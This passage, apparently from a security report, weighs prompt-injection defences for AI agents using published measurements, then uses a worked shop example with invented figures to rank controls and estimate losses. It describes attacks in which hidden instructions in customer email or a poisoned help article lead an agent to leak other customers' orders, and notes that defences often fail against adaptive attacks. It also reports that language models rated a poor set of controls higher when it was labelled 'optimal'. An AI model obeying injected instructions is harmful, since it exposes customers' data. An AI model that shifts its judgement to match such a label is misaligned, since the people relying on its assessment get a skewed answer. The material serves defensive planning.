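The best evidence for low-effort defences comes from INFUSE. On a subset of cases where attacks were usually effective, stronger warnings in the prompt reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Classifiers designed to screen chats for unsafe content reduced it only to about 44%. On AgentDojo, the reminder reduced attack success on DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 22.6% to 4.9% without reducing the number of tasks completed. The prompt defences that Wang and colleagues timed added at most about 5% to the running time.

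A lower success rate helps even if some attacks still succeed. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 22.6% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. At 4.9%, the attacker needs 50 attempts for the same chance, and somebody may notice before then. A guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security similarly says that countermeasures can make attacks more difficult or reduce the damage, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*.

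An attacker can send 50 emails for almost nothing. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* makes the same criticism of an early method of training models to rank instructions by priority. The method's best result was about 95%, and a defence that fails one time in 20 fails too often to rely on.

Easily implemented defences also work unevenly. The reminder that helped DeepSeek so much reduced attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 50.4% to 45.0%. Wang and colleagues found negligible security gains from prompt defences on AgentPI. Some defences may even make agents more susceptible to attack. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several did so by distracting the agents. Spotlighting raised attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.4% to 54.5%, though this increase could be due to chance.

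The worst outcome is that a manager gives the agent more power because it has a partial defence. If the manager lets the recruitment agent email outsiders because its prompt now includes a warning, the company may be worse off than if the agent had neither the warning nor the permission.

A warning is worth adding if a test on the team's own model shows fewer successful attacks and no lost tasks. It is so easy to add that it doesn't need to stop every attack. A filter needs a stricter test, because a bad one can block a large share of the agent's useful work. Neither defence is a good reason to relax the agent's permissions. How much protection a second defence adds also depends on whether it stops attacks that the first one misses. The researchers tested the defences separately, so these results don't show whether it does.

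### What the measurements leave out

None of these figures measures engineering time in a real organisation. Running times and text volumes measure the overhead of a working defence, not the days a company spent writing policies, testing old tasks or handling complaints about blocked ones. The CaMeL researchers describe different parts of the work as "modest" and "extensive", but a manager can't plan staffing from either word.

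The tests also measure little about the size of the harm, because an attack that wastes a few cents counts the same as one that empties an account. They don't cover availability at all. Wang and colleagues find that all 41 defences protect integrity and 17 protect confidentiality, but none protects against attacks that trap an agent in endless work. A team that credited prompt-injection defences with protecting all three properties would overrate them.

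Measured results depend on the judging method. Nguyen and colleagues report average attack success of 19.6% when a language model judges the results and 15.4% when fixed checks do. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent's summary covers every relevant email, and accepts the summary even if it appears inside a made-up tool call, which a user might not accept.

Above all, a control's protection rate on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee that it will protect as well later. When attackers could adapt to a defence, most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack let more attacks through, although CaMeL and ROPE remained largely effective. AgentDojo's attack text is public, so a filter can do well by recognising its wording. The rate can also change when the provider updates the model or the company gives the agent new tools, even if the defence stays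 the same. Instead of just stating that "PIGuard blocks 100% of attacks", an honest risk register entry would name the model, the tasks, the attack set and the date of the test, and the team would rerun the test whenever the model, tasks or attack set changed.

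## Ranking the controls for one customer-service agent

A team that has test results for every defence still has to decide which controls to install and in what order. The following example, including every score, percentage and cost, is invented. A shop runs an agent that reads customers' email, looks up orders and sends replies. Its security team is worried about three attacks. A customer's email could contain hidden instructions that make the agent disclose other people's orders. Someone could poison a help article that the agent consults, so that the agent gives customers false advice. Someone could also flood the agent with messages.

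### Which risk comes first?

The team rates each loss from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Highest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure through an injected email | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Poisoned help article | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Flooding | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Taking the highest rating puts disclosure first and leaves the other two tied. The tie is harmless because, as CERT/CC's *Items with same priority* notes, a team can handle equal items in any order. Taking the sum puts the poisoned article first, because three moderate losses can add up to more than one severe loss. Taking the product also puts it first, but makes the gap look much larger.

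Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, repeats a similar example from Cox and colleagues. Two threats rated (3, 3, 6) and (4, 4, 4) on scales of 1 to 6 tie on the sum, but the second has the higher product. If the team converts the numbers to labels, they become (medium, medium, high) and (medium, medium, medium), and now the first looks worse. (Rozell gives the first product as 36. It is 54, which is still below the second threat's 64.)

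The shop could also weight the three properties. In *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection*, Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues (2014) multiply a threat's danger to each property by that property's importance to the service, then add the three products. If the shop cares equally about integrity and availability, disclosure ranks first again once confidentiality counts for more than one and a third times as much as either. A shop that holds home addresses could easily justify that weight, but it would have to choose the weight before seeing which risk ranks first.

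### Which control comes first?

The team has four controls in mind:

- A text filter deletes suspicious sentences from incoming email.
- Human approval means that an employee reads every reply before it goes out.
- A redesign isolates untrusted text from the part of the agent that looks up orders.
- A rate limit caps the number of messages the agent accepts from each sender.

It rates each one from 1 to 5 for benefit and for ease.

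| Control | Benefit | Ease | Benefit × ease | Benefit ÷ effort | Benefit + ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Human approval | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1.3 | 7 |
| Redesign | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Rate limit | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3.0 | 8 |

Effort here is 6 minus ease, so a control with an ease of 5 has an effort of 1. Multiplying benefit by ease ranks the limit first, followed by approval, the filter and the redesign. Dividing benefit by effort swaps approval and the filter, while adding benefit and ease leaves those two tied.

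Approval has twice the filter's benefit, so it should rank first unless the filter's greater ease more than doubles the filter's score. Multiplying benefit by ease puts approval first, because an ease of 5 instead of 3 raises the filter's score by a factor of only 1.67. Dividing benefit by effort puts the filter first, because an effort of 1 instead of 3 triples its score. The team never judged how many times easier the filter was. Two reasonable formulas can therefore rank the same two controls in opposite orders, even without renumbering the labels.

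### Quadrant charts and dominance

The team can rank controls without a formula by plotting them on a quadrant chart, with benefit on one axis and ease of implementation on the other, each divided in half. High-benefit controls are often called quick wins if they are easy and major projects if they are hard. Easy controls with little benefit can wait for spare time, and hard ones with little benefit are not worth doing.

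The result depends on where the chart's dividing lines go. If 3 counts as high, the limit and approval are quick wins. If 3 counts as low, the limit becomes a spare-time job, approval becomes a major project, and the chart has no quick wins. The filter and the redesign stay in the same place either way. Half of the team's controls have at least one score of 3, which is not unusual on a five-point scale.

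One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. Checking for dominance requires no formula or dividing line. The limit dominates the filter because both have an ease of 5 and the limit has the higher benefit. Among the limit, approval and the redesign, no option dominates another, so choosing between them requires judging how much extra benefit justifies a loss of ease.

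The filter and the limit work against different attacks, and the shop can use both. The limit's dominance would be a reason to drop the filter only if the two were substitutes, like competing products for the same job.

Discarding every dominated control can remove important protections, as the Australian Signals Directorate's table of controls shows. Patching operating systems has low user resistance and medium costs, and it dominates the other seven essential controls on the four published ratings. Turning on operating system features that block common attack techniques is rated "excellent", has low burdens throughout, and dominates every remaining control. A team that kept only undominated controls would therefore keep two of the 37 and lose backups and multi-factor authentication. But for ransomware, the agency puts recovering data first, which makes backups the first job.

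### The same controls in money

Rozell advises replacing ordinal ranking with a simple quantitative model that includes only the essential parameters. Suppose a day of work costs $1,000, and the shop estimates that it loses $200,000 to disclosure and $20,000 to flooding in an average year. Where such loss estimates could come from is a separate problem.

| Control | Loss removed | Yearly saving | Days | First-year net benefit | Return on cost |
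|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 60% of disclosure | $120,000 | 15 | $105,000 | 700% |
| Redesign | 90% of disclosure | $180,000 | 90 | $90,000 | 100% |
| Text filter | 10% of disclosure | $20,000 | 2 | $18,000 | 900% |
| Rate limit | 50% of flooding | $10,000 | 2 | $8,000 | 400% |

The limit falls from first place to last. It got a higher benefit score than the filter because it halves the risk from one attack, while the filter reduces the risk from another by only a tenth. But the score ignored the size of each risk. The limit removes half of $20,000, or $10,000, and the filter removes a tenth of $200,000, or $20,000. Both controls take two days, so the filter removes twice as much risk for the same effort.

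The effort scores also greatly understated the gap between the redesign and the filter. The redesign scored five times as high as the filter but takes 45 times as many days.

Even with costs and benefits in dollars, the ranking depends on the formula. The last column divides net benefit by cost, which is how Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues define return on security investment, and it ranks the filter first and the redesign last. But the filter costs only $2,000, so even a high return on it is a small amount of money. If the shop could install only one control and had enough staff for any of them, it should choose approval, which would leave it $87,000 better off than the filter would.

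The case study by Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues has this problem. A company expects to lose €100,000 a year to malware and can install protection on 1,100 of its 1,800 unprotected computers or on all of them. The smaller option removes 39% of the loss for €18,700, a net benefit of €20,300. The larger option removes 65% for €40,600, a net benefit of €24,400. The researchers recommend the smaller option because it has the higher return, 21.66% against 21.11%.

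Their version of the return also adds the €75,000 yearly value of the company's existing security equipment to the cost in the denominator. The larger option would have the higher return if that equipment were worth more than about €90,000 a year, even though neither option changes the equipment. The larger option is better unless the company can use the extra €21,900 more profitably.

### Choosing a set of controls

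The shop can use more than one control, but it can't simply add up the savings, because the filter, approval and the redesign would then remove 160% of the disclosure loss. If the three work independently, the shop can multiply the shares of the loss that each one leaves. The filter leaves 90% and approval leaves 40%, so together they leave 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. These two save $128,000 and cost $17,000, for a net benefit of $111,000. The limit adds $8,000, bringing the net benefit to $119,000.

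No other set does better in the first year. Four controls give 16 possible sets, few enough to check in a spreadsheet. Adding the redesign to the filter and approval would remove nine-tenths of the remaining 36%, which saves $64,800 but costs $90,000. That addition pays for itself in the first year only if disclosure losses exceed about $278,000. The best set changes once losses reach $275,000, when it becomes worthwhile to replace the filter with the redesign and keep approval.

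The best set also depends on how many days the team has.

| Days available | Best set | First-year net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Filter | $18,000 |
| 4 | Filter, limit | $26,000 |
| 15 | Approval | $105,000 |
| 17 | Approval, limit | $113,000 |
| 19 or more | Filter, approval, limit | $119,000 |

The filter alone is worth more than the limit alone, but it is worth less once approval is in place. Approval already stops most of what the filter would catch, so the filter adds only $6,000, while the limit still adds its full $8,000. A single ranked list can't show this, because the value of a control depends on which others the team has already installed.

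Working down a list sorted by return fails for a different reason. With 15 days, the team would start with the filter, have too few days left for approval, and finish with the limit, which gives $26,000 instead of $105,000. Choosing the best set of controls for a fixed number of days is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing items of different weights and values into a bag of limited capacity. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses controls this way, using implementation effort as the weight.

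The simplest knapsack methods add up the values of individual controls, so they ignore overlap. One remedy is to score whole sets of controls. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) raises a set's score for controls that help each other and subtracts a large penalty for controls that conflict. Another remedy is to apply dominance to sets. This makes much more sense than applying it to single controls, because the sets are alternatives. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes earlier work by Żebrowski and colleagues that selects sets this way. For the shop, comparing days of work with the remaining yearly loss eliminates only five of the 16 sets. One of the five is the filter with approval, because approval with the limit takes the same 17 days and leaves $2,000 less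 in yearly losses.

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) give a small example in which an attacker can reach a database by several routes and the defender can use only two of four controls. The best pair excludes the most effective control, which has an effectiveness of 0.5, and includes one rated only 0.1 that guards the direct route. Checking every combination of controls becomes impractical for large networks, but they report that a specialised solver can handle 20,000 nodes in under four minutes.

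They also had language models judge sets of controls, and found that the models rated a poor set much higher when it was labelled "optimal". A team that asks a chatbot to compare options should therefore avoid hinting at which one the team prefers.

#### Attackers who choose their target

The example minimises total expected loss, but some methods minimise the largest loss at any single target instead. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, assume that an attacker can strike anywhere and judge a set of controls by the damage at the worst-protected target. With 17 days, this rule would choose approval and the filter over approval and the limit, because the largest single loss would be $72,000 instead of $80,000. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025)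 also treats the choice as a game against an attacker.

Which rule is better depends on the attackers. Total loss is a reasonable measure for people who flood shops for amusement, because a rate limit won't make them steal addresses instead. A thief who wants the order database will try every way in, so a control on one route is worth little if another is unprotected.

Fielder and colleagues also include indirect costs, such as slower work and staff bypassing a control that annoys them. In their case study of seven controls and 12 vulnerabilities, two of the three methods gave identical results only when indirect costs were zero. The shop's table leaves out these costs. Approval is the control most likely to have them, since customers must wait for someone to read each reply.

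### How independent are real defences?

Multiplying the missed shares is convenient, but it assumes that an attack which gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past a person. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two defences facing the same inputs. If they miss shares *p* and *q*, the share that both miss is

*pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

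where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Independence means a correlation of 0. For the filter and approval, the formula gives 0.36 + 0.147*ρ*. At a correlation of about 0.20, the combined miss rate reaches 39% and the filter saves no more than its $2,000 cost. At about 0.27 it reaches 40%, the same as approval alone, so the filter catches nothing that a person would have missed. A correlation of 0.27 sounds weak, but with these miss rates it means complete overlap.

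Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on two older open models. Estimates based on each safeguard's separate results made the full stack look safer than it was in every comparison precise enough to judge. The estimates also put refusals of harmless requests at 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. Much of the correlation between the safeguards' failures seems to come from the attacks, because some harmful requests easily get past almost any safeguard. The same is probably true of injected emails, where a polite, plausible request for "my recent orders" may fool both a filter and a tired employee.

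*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) studies a customer-support chatbot, which is a closer match to the shop's agent. It tests every combination of three layers of defence: screening the user's input, marking where each piece of text came from, and checking the output. Without defences, 71.4% of attacks succeeded.

| Layers | Measured attack success | Prediction from multiplying |
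|---|---|---|
| Input, marking | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Input, output | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Marking, output | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

Multiplying overestimated the protection from one pair of layers and underestimated it for another pair and for all three together. One plausible reason is that the input screen can't detect instructions in retrieved documents, so the other layers cover attacks that it always misses.

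There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. The researchers used fixed attacks. They also report fewer wrongly blocked harmless queries with all three layers than with the input screen alone, which shouldn't be possible if any layer can block a query. Their conclusion that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones is wrong, because the separate reductions add up to 79.6 points and the combined reduction is 60.1.

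Overlap also makes it hard to tell how much each control contributes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the system leaked nothing with an output filter alone or with all the defences together. With every defence except the filter, it leaked in only 23 of 5,000 attacks. Whichever a team counts second, the filter or the other defences, will therefore seem to reduce the leak rate by little or nothing.

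The credit a control gets can even depend on what "removing" it means. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway that screens an agent's tool calls in stages, with a classifier that judges only the inputs earlier stages find borderline. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what the gateway then did with those inputs. When the researchers left the classifier running but held its answer fixed, they found it could change at most 152 decisions. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier made hardly any difference, because so few of the classifier's verdicts could affect the outcome.

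The shop could create the same problem by trying to save time. If employees read only the replies to emails that the filter has flagged, approval can't catch any attack the filter misses. Approval's 60% would fall to at most the filter's share, however careful the employees are.

A team adding to its existing controls should therefore measure how many currently successful attacks the new control would stop. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a check on responses stops about 60% of the otherwise successful attacks that get past two earlier layers.

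The redesign decision is less sensitive to all this. Approval alone leaves $80,000 in disclosure losses, so adding a $90,000 redesign can't pay for itself in the first year, no matter how the controls overlap.

### Looking beyond the first year

One year is a short period for judging a redesign that might last five. The result over a longer period depends on whether approval takes its 15 days once or every year.

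| Period | Best set if all costs are one-off | Best set if approval takes 15 days every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Filter, approval, limit ($119,000) | Filter, approval, limit ($119,000) |
| 2 years | Approval, redesign, limit ($297,000) | Filter, redesign, limit ($290,000) |
| 3 years | All four ($499,000) | Filter, redesign, limit ($482,000) |

The redesign belongs in every set from the second year on, although it ranked last under all three scoring formulas. Whether to include the filter matters much less, since with one-off costs it changes the total by only $400 over two or three years. If approval needs 15 days every year, it is not worth adding to the redesign, because it would cost $15,000 a year and prevent less than $12,000 of the remaining losses.

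The calculation also assumes that every control works from the first day. If one engineer spends 90 working days on the redesign, it protects the shop for only 34 weeks of the first year, and its net benefit as the only control falls from $90,000 to about $28,000. Even a shop that has decided on the redesign should usually install approval first. Assuming 250 working days in a year, this saves about $32,000 more over the 105 days needed to finish both than installing the redesign first. Return on cost is more useful for deciding what order to install controls in than for deciding which ones to install, because quick jobs start saving money while the long one is under way.

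The redesign could be worth buying even though it exceeds a published limit on security spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents a result by Gordon and Loeb that the best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the shop that would be about $81,000 a year, less than the redesign costs. But the result relies on assumptions about how spending reduces risk, including that each extra dollar buys less protection than the last, and the shop can't buy part of a redesign. If the redesign were the only control available, the shop would gain $90,000 in the first year by spending 45% of its expected disclosure loss. The limit is a useful warning against overspending, but the shop still needs to do the calculation before rejecting a control.

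### Which guesses matter?

Every figure in this example is invented. A real team could look up the cost of a working day and estimate the days needed for the filter and the limit fairly well, perhaps by trying them on a test system. It would have to guess the time for the redesign, the shares removed and, above all, the yearly losses. Malacaria and Zhang admit that the effectiveness of controls can't be observed directly, though their method needs numbers for it.

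A break-even analysis shows how wrong each guess can be before the decision changes. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the one-year period and the independence assumption.

| Input | Figure used | When the best set changes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly disclosure loss | $200,000 | Below $50,000 the filter drops out; above $275,000 the redesign replaces it |
| Yearly flooding loss | $20,000 | Below $4,000 the limit drops out |
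| Disclosure removed by the filter | 10% | Below 2.5% the filter drops out |
| Disclosure removed by approval | 60% | Below about 48% the redesign replaces approval; above 90% the filter drops out |
| Disclosure removed by the redesign | 90% | Never, even at 100% |
| Days for approval | 15 | Above 36 the redesign replaces approval |
| Days for the redesign | 90 | Below 69 the redesign replaces approval |

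The filter would pay for itself even if its percentage were much lower. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* found that a content filter reduced the success of simple attacks by 78% but of sophisticated ones by only 42%. If the shop's filter lost the same proportion of its effect, it would still stop more than 5%, enough to cover its cost.

Approval's rank is less certain. If the 15 days cover only setup, the shop can spend 21 days reading replies before the redesign becomes the better choice. At 30 seconds per reply and the same daily rate, that is about 1,700 replies a month, which a busy shop could exceed in a week. The team should count its replies before debating the exact size of the disclosure loss.

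Varying one figure at a time can also make a decision look more certain than it is. A disclosure loss of $250,000 or a 75-day redesign would not change the best set on its own, but both together would favor the filter and the redesign, which give $150,500 against $143,000 for the filter and approval. Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation that varies losses and frequencies over 250 runs. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) replaces fixed payoffs with ranges of possible outcomes before solving the knapsack problem. For four controls, a spreadsheet with a low, middle and high value for each guess is probably enough.

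The biggest gap is the poisoned help article, which had the highest sum of impact ratings but counts as zero in all of these calculations because it has no loss estimate. If the redesign also prevented 90% of the losses from poisoned articles, and approval prevented none, the redesign would replace approval in the first year once those losses exceeded about $23,000. That is slightly more than the estimated loss from flooding, the risk with the lowest sum.

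## Deriving scores from code, attack records and loss models

The shop's ranking of controls depended mostly on its unmeasured estimate that disclosure would cost it $200,000 a year. Researchers have tried to replace such guesses with evidence from source code, public catalogues of weaknesses, and models of how an attack leads to a loss. SSVC uses a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score.

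### Feasibility from a code repository

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, rate how feasible an attack is from files that anyone can inspect. To score rate limiting, for example, an assessor checks a project's documentation and configuration files. The score is 0 for no limit, 1 for a fixed limit, 2 for a separate limit per customer and 3 for a limit that adapts to traffic. The framework has 62 controls of this kind. Once the assessor has scored them, fixed rules produce the result:

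1. The rules link controls to the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. A mitigation can have mandatory controls and alternative ones. Its strength is the lowest score among the mandatory controls or the highest among the alternatives, whichever is lower.
2. Each attack technique has core mitigations, which block it directly, and optional ones, such as monitoring.
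3. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, the technique's feasibility is 3, the worst level. Feasibility is 0 only if every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one is at 2 or more.

Like the highest-value rule in FIPS 199, these rules only compare scores, so they are valid on an ordinal scale. The researchers also used a solver to search for inputs that would make the program violate its rules, such as a case in which strengthening a control makes an attack look more feasible. All 302 checks passed, which shows that the program follows its rules, but the rules may not match how attackers behave.

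Huang and colleagues tested the framework on five open-source AI projects, using 54 attack techniques and the 15 controls that can be observed in a public repository. They counted a control as missing if they found no evidence of it. They then recalculated the results as if each project had perfected up to eight controls, including vulnerability scanning and fixed software versions. The summary index in the table is calculated by multiplying each technique's feasibility by its impact and adding up the products.

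| Project | Summary index | Techniques at the worst feasibility level |
|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 → 184 | 19 → 19 |
| vLLM | 232 → 210 | 25 → 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 → 256 | 42 → 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 → 230 | 30 → 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 → 266 | 54 → 43 |

The index fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least 19 techniques at 3, the worst level. A technique stays at 3 as long as one core mitigation is missing, and the eight improvements didn't include access control, rate limits or abuse detection. A team that looked only at the index could easily miss how many techniques were still at 3.

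The researchers also added automated code scanning and a generated list of software components to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, the score for one technique fell from 1 to 0. A single new workflow file raised KServe's score for vulnerability scanning from 0 to 3, because the score depends on whether the scan exists, not on whether it has caught anything.

### What a constant impact rating costs

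The framework's impact scale runs from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe), but in their experiments Huang and colleagues gave every technique in every project a 2. They chose a constant because a public repository doesn't show who runs the software or what they use it for, and because they wanted any change in the results to come from feasibility alone.

This is reasonable for testing the rules, but it means that the index is twice the sum of the feasibility levels. The cassava example, a demonstration project that classifies plant leaves, gets the worst index of the five. vLLM, an engine for running large language models, gets a much better one, although anyone who considered the possible damage would probably worry more about it.

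The constant can also reverse the order of two attacks. Suppose one technique has a feasibility of 3 and another 2. With impact fixed at 2, they score 6 and 4. If impact were instead rated 1 (limited harm) for the first and 3 (severe harm) for the second, they would score 3 and 6. KServe's 19 most feasible techniques all tie, so its developers can't use the scores to decide which to address first.

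In real use, the system's owner is supposed to supply or approve the impact ratings. If people disagree, the researchers recommend recording the lowest and highest levels and reporting the highest, which avoids false precision. This is sensible, but it means half of the score depends on the panel's judgement again.

### Two assessors, the same files

The feasibility scores also depend on judgement. A second assessor independently rescored KServe and vLLM from the same files. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%), differed by one level in 11, and differed by more than one level in the remaining case. In nine of the 18 matches, neither assessor had found any evidence. In the 21 cases where at least one had found evidence, they agreed only nine times.

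Huang and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to affect the results much, because most are only one level apart. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. That difference matters most because a core mitigation scored 0 automatically puts a technique at the worst level. Huang and colleagues don't report how the second assessor's scores would have affected the feasibility results.

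Someone also has to choose how to treat the links between controls and mitigations. When the researchers treated every linked control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324, the maximum, and the eight improvements made no difference. When they treated all linked controls as alternatives, the improvements lowered the index by 10% to 23%. The calculation is repeatable once that choice is made.

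### MCP-in-SoS and the catalogues

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) also starts from code, but takes likelihood and impact from public catalogues. It examines Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers from 222 popular Python projects on GitHub. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a standard for connecting AI systems to tools such as databases.

Scanning programs searched each project for known types of weakness. The researchers matched these to CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, and CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns. They then multiplied five numbers for each weakness:

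- The likelihood of attack, from CAPEC
- The likelihood of exploitation, from CWE
- The number of stages of development at which the weakness can enter the software, from CWE
- The typical severity of the attack, from CAPEC
- The number of types of consequence listed, from CWE

The first three make up likelihood and the last two impact. The scans produced 15,962 findings, and 191 of the 222 projects had at least one weakness that the researchers could match. The most common weakness, with 30% of all findings, was missing authorisation, where a server doesn't check whether a user may do something. It scored 33.3 out of 100, compared with 100 for incorrect permissions on a critical resource and 83.3 for SQL injection.

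#### Evidence or older judgements?

The findings are evidence about the code, since each refers to a particular place that a developer can check. But the likelihood and severity labels are general judgements about typical attacks on typical software. Kumar and colleagues repeat a warning from MITRE, which publishes both catalogues, that the true values can vary widely between deployments.

The CWE labels fit prompt injection poorly. The closest one describes a program with its own privileges acting on someone else's behalf, and it scores only 5. The researchers acknowledge that the weakness's real importance depends on which tools and data the server can reach. A team that followed the scores would leave prompt injection until near the end, even on a server that can read every customer record.

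Counting catalogue entries gives a weakness one point per type of consequence, whether it can crash a server or let an attacker run any code. The score therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone filled in the entry. It also combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, although CWE lists consequences such as reading data and crashing a program separately.

#### What happens to incomplete entries

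CWE has no likelihood label for 76% of its weaknesses, and CAPEC has none for 44% of its attack patterns. If only one catalogue has a label, Kumar and colleagues use it for both. Since they score "high" as 3, a single "high" contributes a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 to the product. This counts one judgement twice, as the extra exploitability column in Microsoft's table does.

If neither catalogue has a label, the researchers generally drop the entry, which affects the total score in the same way as rating the weakness harmless. This also favours well-documented weaknesses over new ones, which is a serious drawback for a technology as recent as MCP.

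The researchers made exceptions for five of the 51 types of weakness they found, filling in missing values by hand, mostly from related entries. For incorrect authorisation, they used values from a broader category, which gave it the third-highest score, 75. That score may be right, but it results from their choice of substitute.

#### What "high risk" means here

The researchers rate a whole project by combining the severity and number of its findings, taking a logarithm, and rescaling the results so that the lowest-scoring project gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Scores from 60 to 80 count as high, and scores above 80 count as very high. Two-thirds of the 191 projects are in these two bands.

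The logarithm keeps a few extreme projects from compressing the rest into a narrow range, but it also affects the labels. Suppose the lowest project scores 5 before scaling, the highest 125 and a third 40. The third project's scaled score is 29 (low) without the logarithm and 65 (high) with it. Adding one much worse project to the sample would lower every existing score except the lowest. The labels therefore rank projects within the sample, and "high" doesn't correspond to any particular chance of an attack or amount of damage.

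Kumar and colleagues also look for weaknesses that occur together. Of the projects with weaknesses in their tools, 87% also have weaknesses in a group that includes access control, which the researchers interpret as a chain an attacker could follow. But 154 of the 191 projects with matched weaknesses lack proper authorisation, so at least 81% of all these projects have a weakness in that group. The 87% is therefore only slightly higher than it would be if the two kinds of weakness were unrelated.

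The study doesn't compare its scores with real incidents. For choosing controls, the counts are more useful than the scores. If 154 projects lack proper authorisation, fixing that is a good place to start, whatever severity rating the weakness has in the catalogues.

### Building a loss estimate from steps

A loss model replaces the labels with quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four:

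Expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

They developed the method for criminals and spies who use AI in their attacks, but the same structure can describe attacks on an AI system. Here is how the shop might have arrived at its $200,000, again with invented figures:

1. Twenty attackers each send ten malicious emails a year, for a total of 200 attempts.
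2. The agent follows the hidden instruction in 10% of attempts.
3. When it does, it finds another customer's orders 50% of the time.
4. When it finds them, the reply reaches the attacker 40% of the time.
5. The probability of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, which gives four successful attacks a year.
6. Each one costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $200,000.

Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. If the shop instead estimated how often replies reach attackers in general, it couldn't simply multiply the figures.

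When an attacker has only one route, halving the probability of success at any step halves the expected loss. If there are two independent routes, with success probabilities of 2% and 1%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98%. Halving the 2% lowers that total by only about a third, because the other route is still open.

The model is useful for comparing controls because each control changes a particular number. A rate limit lowers the number of attempts, a filter lowers the 10%, and human approval lowers the 40%. If the shop let the agent see only the sender's own orders, and this cut the 50% to 5%, the expected loss would fall to $20,000.

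FAIR, created by Jack Jones, has much the same structure. It multiplies the frequency of loss events by the size of each loss. The frequency is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt causes a loss, which is 200 × 0.02 = 4 for the shop. FAIR divides the loss into primary losses, such as staff time spent on the response, and secondary losses, from the reactions of customers or regulators. This division makes the shop less likely to overlook secondary losses, but the shop still has to estimate them. If it spends $15,000 on each response and there is a 10% chance of $350,000 in fines and lost business, the expected loss per event is $15,000 + 0.10 × $350,000 = $50,000.

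### Getting the missing numbers from experts

Attackers rarely publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists. Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates and the reasons for them, and each expert makes a final estimate alone.

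For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. An expert might say that the agent will follow hidden instructions in 5% to 20% of attempts, most likely 10%, with 80% confidence.

In a small first test of the method, the researchers changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot a badly wrong number, but it doesn't show that the original numbers were right.

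*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger trial covering nine types of attack. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and they provided estimates for one type, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates, which takes weeks or months. The estimates for the other eight types came from five experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

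The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a loss, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. An expert who disagrees with everyone else has reason to be less confident and give a wider range, but only some of the experts did so consistently.

On the same ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, these differences compounded. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

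### Carrying the uncertainty through

The researchers fit a curve to each expert's range, then run a Monte Carlo simulation that draws its inputs from these curves.

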